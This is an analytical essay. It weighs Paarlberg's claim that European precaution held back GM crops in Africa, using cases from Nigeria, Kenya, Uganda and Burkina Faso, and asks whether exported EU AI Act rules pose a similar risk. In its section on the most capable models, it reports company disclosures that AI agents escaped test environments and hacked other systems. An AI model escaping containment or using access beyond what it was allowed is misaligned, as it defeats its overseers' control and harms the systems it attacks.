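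The release was expected in 2017 but came in 2019, two years late. The second year's loss counts for slightly less because it comes a year later. The total loss ranges from $65 million ($33.1 million plus $31.9 million) to about $91 million ($46.6 million plus $44.8 million).

Regulation did not cause all of this delay. The 2017 date was the developers' own target, taken from a 2012 progress report, and plant breeders often miss their targets. The last step in 2019 was registration with the committee that names and releases crop varieties, which is separate from the biosafety review. Zambrano and colleagues call the registration timely. Growers then needed until 2021 to multiply the seed. But the 2017 target already allowed for years of regulated field trials, so the calculation leaves out any time those trials added.

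Wesseler and colleagues also asked when a regulator would be right to wait. If a harm might be irreversible and more information is coming, waiting has some value in itself. They calculated that waiting is justified if the regulator fears at least about 68 cents of possible harm for each dollar of benefit lost. This makes precaution easier to defend than Paarlberg allows, but a regulator still has to identify a harm of roughly that size, and the safety evidence on Bt crops gives little reason to expect one.

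### What farmers gained, and why few have the seed

The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) tested the cowpea on Nigerian farms in 2023, and Amare, Andam and colleagues (2025) described the trial in *The Impact of Genetically Modified Cowpea on Yields, Postharvest Losses, and Profitability*. They randomly assigned 240 communities in two states to three equal groups and picked five farmers in each community. The first group received the GM seed with fertiliser and insecticide, the second the GM seed alone, and the third a conventional improved variety. Every farmer received training and enough seed for about a tenth of a hectare. Field staff measured the plots by GPS and weighed the harvests.

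Farmers with the GM seed had 21% higher yields than those with the conventional variety, and 49% higher net margins (sales minus costs and spoiled crop). The 49% is probably too low, because the researchers divided the gain of 225,000 naira a hectare (about $290) by 459,000 naira, which matches the average for all the farmers in the trial. The farmers with conventional seed averaged 304,000 naira, which would make the gain 74%.

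Farmers who received fertiliser and insecticide with their GM seed had the highest yields, at 558 kilograms a hectare. Those with GM seed alone harvested 530 kilograms, and those with conventional seed 452. The differences in yield and margin between the two GM groups are small enough to be chance. The only clear effect of the extra inputs was to reduce the share of the harvest that spoiled. Even the best group harvested less than a fifth of the 2,900 kilograms that AATF gives as the variety's yield, so pod borers were only one of the farmers' problems.

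USAID paid for much of the trial and had also supported the development of the cowpea, so it had an interest in a good result. The researchers limited the risk of bias by registering their design and analysis plan in advance. More seriously, the trial covered one season and gave the seed away, so it can't show whether farmers would buy the seed or keep growing the crop. Amare and colleagues themselves point to Bangladesh, where a similar trial of Bt eggplant reported large gains, but a follow-up five years later found that most farmers had stopped growing it.

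The trial's yield gain is well above the 12.5% that Wesseler and colleagues assumed, but few farmers appear to have adopted the crop. Mockshell, Asante-Addo and colleagues (2024, *Impact Evaluation of the Use of PBR Cowpea in Nigeria*) interviewed farmers and seed dealers in the same two states in early 2023 and found nobody growing the GM cowpea. Most had never heard of it, and no local market sold the seed. In February 2026, IFPRI researchers still described commercial uptake as low (Ambler and Hollerich, *Growing Resilience*). Nigeria grows cowpea on millions of hectares, but Ipinyomi and colleagues put the country's GM area at 10,000 hectares.

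Five years of slow uptake don't disprove a forecast of 40% adoption after 20 years, since the forecast assumes a slow start. But the estimated cost of delay depends heavily on that forecast. If adoption stopped at 4%, the two-year loss would be roughly a tenth as large, or $7 million to $9 million.

Nigerian farmers also face a seed problem that biosafety regulators don't deal with. Ambler and Hollerich report that farmers still plant varieties 14 to 26 years old although breeders have released better ones, and that hardly any farmers in one study had heard of the newer varieties. When researchers handed out trial packs, adoption rose by 30 to 49 percentage points. Cowpea seed is particularly hard to sell because farmers save it from their own harvest and share it with neighbours, so seed companies get few repeat customers. Paarlberg had predicted that private companies would not fill the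 gap left by public research.

Ghana approved the cowpea in 2022, and farmers in the north report higher yields and less spraying. Ipinyomi and colleagues found that there, too, shortages of certified seed, farm advisers and information now limit the crop's spread more than regulation does.

### Two crops that disappointed

Burkina Faso gave up its GM crop, Bt cotton, because of problems with the fibre, not safety concerns. The country's cotton companies lend farmers seed and fertiliser and buy the whole harvest, so Bt cotton spread quickly after its release in 2008. By 2015 Burkina Faso was Africa's largest grower of it. The plants needed about a sixth of the usual pesticide. But Monsanto had bred the Bt genes into local varieties known for their long fibres, and the new plants produced shorter fibres and less fibre for each kilogram picked. Breeders could not explain why. The companies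 were losing money on cotton that had previously sold at a premium, so they decided to remove the Bt varieties entirely by the 2017/18 season, although farmers were happy with them.

No regulator or European campaigner forced this decision. A safety review would not have prevented it, because short fibres are not a safety risk. Ipinyomi and colleagues add that the withdrawal influenced other African governments that were considering GM crops, so some of the later caution came from experience in Africa.

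Drought-tolerant maize matters more for Paarlberg's argument, because he gave it the last chapter of *Starved for Science*. A partnership called Water Efficient Maize for Africa began developing it in 2008 with a gene from Monsanto. The gene had fairly little effect. In 2011 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) concluded that the maize withstood drought no better than some conventional varieties already bred for dry regions. A plant's response to drought depends on many genes acting together, unlike resistance to caterpillars, which can come from a single bacterial gene.

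South Africa has the most permissive record on GM crops in Africa, and its regulators approved the trait by itself in 2015. They refused a version that combined it with insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, because the trial data did not show convincingly that it worked. The agriculture minister upheld that refusal in 2019. In October 2024 the Supreme Court of Appeal set aside the 2015 approval in a case brought by the African Centre for Biodiversity, a campaign group. The judges found that officials had not properly considered the risks to the environment, a reason much closer to precaution than the regulators' earlier concern about poor evidence of benefit.

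Conventional breeders produced drought-tolerant maize for Africa before GM developers did. Nature reported in 2014 that a project called Drought Tolerant Maize for Africa had produced 153 varieties for 13 countries. These varieties matched commercial seed in good rains and yielded up to 30% more in drought. African farmers who could get the conventional seed therefore lost much less from the slow progress of the GM version than Paarlberg feared.

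Nigeria and Ethiopia have since approved TELA maize, which combines the drought gene with a Bt gene. Ethiopia's three varieties reportedly yield up to 60% more than conventional maize. That figure is a best case under good conditions, and the Bt gene could account for most of the gain. Insects may also become resistant to the maize, as they did in South Africa, where growers had to replace their first Bt maize around 2010.

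### Where law and politics did block GM crops

Kenya supports Paarlberg's argument much better. It passed a biosafety law in 2009 and set up a regulator, but in November 2012 the cabinet bypassed the regulator and banned the import and open cultivation of GM crops. Weeks earlier a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini had reported tumours in rats fed GM maize, and Kenya's health minister cited the study. The journal retracted it a year later, but the ban stayed. The government never published the report a task force gave it in 2014.

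Kenya's cabinet lifted the ban in October 2022, and opponents went to court within two weeks. Kenya Law's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025) sets out what followed. In December 2022 the High Court suspended the decision, citing the precautionary principle. In October 2023 a separate environment court ruled that Kenya's safeguards were adequate, and in November 2024 the High Court threw out the remaining petitions because the environment court had already settled the matter. The petitioners appealed, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal barred the government from taking further steps towards importing or growing GM crops until the court had decided the appeal. The judges also relied on the precautionary principle, and noted that the government's side had not disputed that GM crops would be very hard to withdraw once they had spread.

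They expected the delay to last "a couple of months". In August 2026, USDA staff in Nairobi were still writing of Kenya's "long-standing ban" (Gitonga and Kimitei, *Dry Weather Decimates Kenyan Harvest*, 2026). A month earlier, the biosafety regulator had told border officers not to let in any GM product the regulator hadn't cleared, according to allAfrica's *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance* (2026).

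Drought has halved Kenya's expected maize harvest to 2.2 million tonnes, and Gitonga and Kimitei estimate that the country must import a record 2.3 million. They expect Zambia, Tanzania and Uganda, which grow non-GM maize, to export a total of about 1.6 million tonnes to all buyers. South Africa has 2.5 million tonnes to sell, but most of it is GM. Wandile Sihlobo, who had criticised Zambia's rule in 2024, has urged Kenya to drop its own (allAfrica's *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026)). He had earlier recommended Zimbabwe's food-only imports to Kenya too, according to Freight News' *Lifting ban on GM maize imports prudent for Kenya*. The ban closes off the region's largest surplus of white maize, and Kenya also charges a 50% tariff on maize from the Americas.

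The French study and the later campaign both show European influence in Kenya. Greenpeace Africa called the 2025 ruling a triumph for farmers and consumers. But the petitioners included a Kenyan peasants' league and the Law Society of Kenya, and the judges were applying Kenyan law. Even if precaution came from abroad, it now has strong support in Kenya and doesn't need European money to continue.

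Uganda has no law under which anyone could release a GM crop, even after a successful trial. It has approved more than 17 field trials since 2007, including trials of bananas that resist bacterial wilt, a disease that can wipe out a whole plantation. Parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017 and a revised one in 2018, but President Yoweri Museveni sent both back.

Wesseler and colleagues estimated that each year's delay in introducing the banana cost Uganda $57 million to $97 million, more than for any other crop they studied. They also wrote that Uganda could have introduced a banana resistant to a leaf disease in 2007 and saved 500 to 5,500 lives. That date is too early, because field trials of the banana only began that year. A fairer start is 2020, when developers expected to release the wilt-resistant banana. Under the model's assumptions, six years of delay from then would cost $310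 million to $530 million, although nobody knows whether the banana would have been ready on time or how many farmers would have planted it. Even so, this is probably the largest loss in Africa that can be traced mainly to the lack of a law.

Egypt's case is closer to Paarlberg's trade channel. Egypt approved a Bt maize in 2008 and suspended it in 2012, during a period of political upheaval. Ipinyomi and colleagues list several causes, including distrust of Monsanto, the lack of a full biosafety law and fear of losing fruit and vegetable sales in Europe.

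### Have African governments followed Europe's change of course?

If African governments restricted GM crops because Europe did, we might expect them to relax their rules when Europe does. The EU has begun to relax its rules for gene-edited crops. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to treat many of these plants much like conventional ones, provided ordinary breeding could also have produced the changes. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old GMO law. The lighter rules also exclude plants edited to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide, so the agreement doesn't loosen the restrictions on Bt crops.

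Kenya and Nigeria had exemptions for gene-edited products in place by 2022, well before the European agreement. The Ethiopian official Tewolde Egziabher had led the African negotiators in demanding a strict Cartagena Protocol, and in 2009 Ethiopia passed a very restrictive law, partly to protect its reputation as a supplier of organic coffee and spices. It loosened that law in 2015, approved Bt cotton in 2018 and released TELA maize in February 2025. This maize carries added genes, and the EU still regulates crops of that kind as strictly as before.

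These governments did not wait for European permission, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Paarlberg's argument. The evidence still fits a weaker version, in which Europe helped create strict rules that local politics then kept in place. Kenya is the best example. Its regulator accepts gene editing and has approved GM maize, but a court order still blocks the maize, and Europe's new policy on gene editing gives the judges no reason to lift the order.

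## Does the warning apply to exported AI rules?

Critics of European technology policy now make nearly the same complaint about AI that Paarlberg made about GM crops. They argue that the EU writes strict rules to suit rich countries, and that poorer countries then adopt the rules and lose more from them than Europe does.

### How EU rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is de facto when firms follow EU rules in other markets too, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own law. Africa's biosafety laws are an example of the de jure form, to the extent that Europe inspired them.

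*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied Bradford's theory to the draft EU AI Act. A firm first decides whether to comply so that it can sell in the EU, and then whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere. It is more likely to do both if the market is large, the regulators are competent, customers keep buying despite a higher price, and maintaining two versions is expensive. The EU's rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere, or firms would have nothing to change. Siegmann and Anderljung expected these conditions to hold for AI in medical devices and for some software that manages workers. They thought a de facto effect was less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, whose markets tend to be regional.

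Siegmann and Anderljung gave four reasons why a government might copy the rules. It may think they are good, or the EU may promote them in international bodies. Firms in the country may already comply with the EU's rules, so a matching law would add little to their costs. Or the EU may reward copying, for instance through trade terms. Most of this overlaps with Paarlberg's channels of culture, multilateral assistance, trade and aid, although Siegmann and Anderljung do not list NGOs separately. They tentatively concluded that both forms were likely for parts of the Act, and that copying was most likely in countries that trade heavily with the EU.

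### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for facial images. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit, but the makers of these systems must manage the risks, keep records and show that the systems meet the law's standards. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most systems fall into the lowest level, which carries no new duties.

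Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) calculations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU’s AI Act* (2025). Makers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*.

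The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57 and stressed in its press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the main provisions remained. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo saw that as the problem, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only bought itself time.

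Even so, a country that had copied the Act in 2024, including its dates, would now be stricter than Europe. Kenya's court order against GM maize shows that a precautionary rule can outlast the circumstances that led to it.

### The critics' case

Bhatti's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) is the fullest version of the complaint. Its publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. Bhatti calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that the rules raise costs, slow the adoption of technology and favour large Western firms, which can afford to comply. Poorer countries have no vote on the rules, and few have the staff to enforce them.

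Bhatti cites GM crops as a precedent, writing that the EU led the way in spreading its policy through the Cartagena Protocol. Bhatti's source is a 2020 magazine article by ITIF's own president, Robert Atkinson. The article leaves out the African negotiators' demand for a stricter treaty, so the precedent is weaker than Bhatti suggests.

South Africa's Free Market Foundation made a similar argument in a September 2025 report, which it summarised in *The ‘Brussels Effect’ and imperialism of expediency* (2025). The foundation puts more of the blame on South African politicians, who in its view copy European models out of laziness. One of its examples is the country's data protection act, which it says mirrors the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But South Africa passed that act in 2013, three years before the EU adopted the GDPR. The act does owe a good deal to an older European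 directive.

The two organisations also disagree about South Africa's AI policy. The Free Market Foundation believes that the government's AI framework is "subtly" meant to bring future rules into line with the AI Act. Bhatti praises South Africa for avoiding rules of that kind. The disagreement suggests that European influence is hard to recognise in a policy document that has not yet become law.

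ITIF and the Free Market Foundation both have reasons to prefer light regulation. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past year, and several of these companies make models that the AI Act regulates. The Free Market Foundation campaigns for economic freedom and asks its readers for donations. These interests are a good reason to check both organizations' figures, though they don't make their arguments wrong.

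### Does the evidence support them?

Most of Bhatti's evidence concerns the GDPR, not AI. The three countries in the report that have passed or proposed laws like the AI Act are Brazil, Peru and Turkey, none of them in Africa.

The most striking African figure comes from an earlier ITIF study, *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally, What They Cost* (Cory and Dascoli, 2021), which estimates that restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's gross output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018. The estimate comes from a model, and nobody observed such a fall.

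Cory and Dascoli had no direct measure of how tightly each country restricts data, so they built a proxy on a scale of 0 to 6 from the OECD's general indicators of business regulation. For 2013 they used indicators of barriers to start-ups and of regulatory opacity. The OECD then changed its indicators, so for 2018 they used five others, such as the complexity of regulatory procedures and barriers in service industries. They estimated from data on 28 developed countries that a one-point rise goes with about 7% less output. South Africa's score rose by 1.30 points, which at 7% per point corresponds to 9.1% less output.

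South Africa was not one of the 28 countries, and some of the rise in its score may come from the change of indicators. Cory and Dascoli call such estimates indicative and warn that the proxy may be too high or too low for a particular country. The dates don't fit Bhatti's argument either. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and most of South Africa's data protection act did not apply until July 2020, so neither can have reduced output between 2013 and 2018.

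Bhatti also refers to the GDPR's "data localisation requirements", meaning rules that make firms keep data inside a country. The GDPR has no general rule of this kind. It restricts transfers to countries whose data protection the EU has not judged adequate, but firms can still send data there under approved contracts. Cory and Dascoli wrote, more cautiously, that these restrictions could make the GDPR a localisation rule in practice.

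The evidence about regulators is better. Bhatti reports that Kenya's data protection authority had a 76% resource gap under its 2022–2025 plan. In 2022 Cape Verde's authority issued more than 1,300 authorisations for sending data abroad and no fines. This supports the complaint that European-style law can take up scarce officials' time with paperwork. But Cape Verde's authority, unlike a biosafety committee that approves nothing, let these transfers go ahead.

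### What African governments have done

Mauritius published Africa's first national AI strategy in 2018. More than a dozen African countries have since produced some kind of AI policy, and the African Union has its own strategy. Two technology law scholars, Yilma and Mutung'u, describe these policies in an article republished by Stuff, a South African technology site. Kenya and Ethiopia have also drafted AI laws, which follow the EU in banning some uses and setting requirements for others according to risk. Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria are considering legislation. Yilma and Mutung'u name no African country with a dedicated AI law in force.

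African governments already regulate AI through other laws. Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, points to data protection acts, limits on automated decisions and conditions for selling software to the state. Sidney thinks the rules are often well designed but that African markets are too small for governments to make foreign companies obey them.

Kenya's bill has made the most visible progress, but it has stalled. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the country had an AI strategy, a draft policy and a proposed law. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that a Senate committee rejected the bill in October because it feared that harsh penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation. The committee has recommended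 that the Senate drop the bill and wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Kenyan politicians thus considered the drawbacks of a European-style law before it took effect, whereas with GM crops Kenya imposed a ban first and took ten years to lift it.

Yilma and Mutung'u agree with the critics that Africa should not copy Europe, but for nearly the opposite reason. They want AI legislation, and they worry that a law written for well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights will protect nobody in countries that have neither. Many African countries already have data protection laws but no working authority to enforce them. Hospitals in Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer without specific rules, and automated moderation of online content works badly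 in African languages. If such a system makes a mistake, the patient or user has little protection.

Until better laws exist, Yilma and Mutung'u want governments to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare. This is stricter than the AI Act, which allows medical AI if its makers meet the requirements. African scholars who reject the European model are not necessarily less cautious than Europe. A moratorium would also come closer to repeating what happened with GM crops than anything in the European law. Stopping a screening tool could leave patients without a diagnosis in districts that have no specialist to read X-rays.

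### Do the same channels operate?

Culture seems to be the strongest of Paarlberg's five channels for AI. Yilma and Mutung'u suspect that some governments legislate to look modern, and note that Africa's first data protection and cybercrime laws also drew directly on European texts. Aid plays some part. Bhatti reports that the EU supported Kenya's data protection bill and later held it up as a model, but gives no example of European donors asking an African government for an AI law.

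Trade gives governments a reason to copy EU data protection law, because a country whose protections the EU judges adequate can receive Europeans' personal data freely. Bhatti cites a study in which adequacy status was associated with up to 14% more digital trade. By mid-2025, no country in sub-Saharan Africa had this status. Morocco, which wants to attract data business from Europe, has kept its data protection law close to European norms, according to Sidney.

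Countries get no such reward for copying the AI Act. A Kenyan company that sells AI in the EU must obey the Act whatever Kenyan law requires, and one that sells only in Kenya need not. AI also cannot contaminate other exports. British supermarkets worried that GM maize might affect Zambian vegetables, but they have no reason to care whether a bank in Lusaka uses AI to assess loans. The fear of losing exports, which did much to spread caution about GM crops, is therefore largely missing.

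Multilateral assistance and NGO campaigns also look weaker. AI has no equivalent of the Cartagena Protocol or the UN's biosafety programme. Some outside pressure is for lighter rules, as American lobbying was over GM crops. In *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) argue that trade agreements that limit data regulation could undercut governments' ability to govern data.

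### Bans and duties

An understaffed regulator can keep out a GM seed by doing nothing. Under the AI Act, by contrast, most AI systems are legal unless they are banned. Even a high-risk system usually needs no permit from a public authority, because its maker can generally check it against the requirements. If an African government copied this law but failed to fund the regulator, the law would probably go unenforced rather than block the technology, as Yilma and Mutung'u also expect.

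A government could still turn the European model into a barrier by requiring companies to get a licence before they launch a product. The GM record suggests checking any African bill closely for this requirement. Whether a product is legal before the regulator has made a decision matters more than the bill's use of Europe's four levels of risk.

Duties can also keep products out if companies decide that a market is not worth the trouble. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* finds increasing evidence that technology firms are prepared to withhold services from Europe or offer worse versions there. African countries are more exposed because their markets are smaller. But a company that has already adapted its product for Europe can meet an identical African law cheaply, and may find a law written for local conditions more expensive. The main cost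 of copying would then fall on African start-ups that don't sell in Europe and would have to comply for the first time. Bhatti's examples of withheld AI products all come from Europe, so the danger to Africa is plausible but undocumented.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The charge that Europeans are exporting a luxury doesn't fit AI well. Paarlberg's argument depends on Europeans losing almost nothing when they blocked GM crops, but they do lose from rules that slow down AI, because European companies, hospitals and office workers use it. This gives the EU a reason to correct its own mistakes, and it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems within two years of the Act coming into force. By contrast, its rules on GM crops stood for more than two decades before it agreed to relax them for some gene-edited plants.

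The loss to a poor country could still be larger than Europe's, as Paarlberg argued for GM crops. A screening tool or a farm advice service is worth more where doctors and farm advisers are scarce. But Bhatti has no estimate for AI like the one Wesseler and colleagues made for the delay of GM cowpea in Nigeria, and the GDPR studies can't supply one.

The risks also fall on different people. A farmer who plants a Bt crop takes most of the financial risk and gets much of the benefit. When a lender uses AI to refuse loans, the lender saves money and the applicant suffers from any errors, often without knowing a machine made the decision. Applicants can't protect themselves by choosing another product, as a farmer can by choosing another seed. This is an ordinary argument for consumer protection that doesn't depend on precaution about unknown dangers.

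### Everyday uses and the most capable models

The GM analogy fits everyday uses of AI better than it fits the most capable models. An error by a crop disease app or a loan-scoring system mostly harms people in the country that uses it, so that country's government can reasonably set its own balance of risk and benefit. Regulators can also test many of these systems before deciding, for example by comparing a tuberculosis tool's readings with confirmed diagnoses from local patients. A government that refused such a tool because Europe classes medical AI as high-risk, without looking at the results, would repeat the mistake Paarlberg described.

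The most capable AI models differ from GM crops in the evidence of harm. After decades of use, there is no good evidence that approved GM crops are unsafe to eat, but warning signs about AI appeared quickly. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These cases don't show how much damage such agents could do or whether a farm advice app is safe. But a rule requiring developers to assess and contain their most capable models addresses a problem that has already occurred, whereas European regulators could refuse a GM crop over a risk that nobody had found.

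Harm from AI can also cross borders much more easily than harm from GM crops. Pollen from GM maize may reach a neighbour's field, but an AI agent can attack a computer on another continent. An African hospital or bank could be a victim even if its government had banned AI. African governments can do little about this through their own laws, since the leading developers are in the United States and China and, as Sidney observes, African states have little leverage over them.

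For these models, the de facto Brussels effect could help Africa. If a developer makes a model safer in order to sell it in Europe, and releases the same version everywhere, Africans get some of the protection without paying for a regulator, though they also share any delay or loss of features. Copying the European rules for such models into African law would add little protection but also cost local companies little, because few if any train models near the EU's threshold. The duties on everyday uses, however, could burden a start-up in Nairobi or Lagos.
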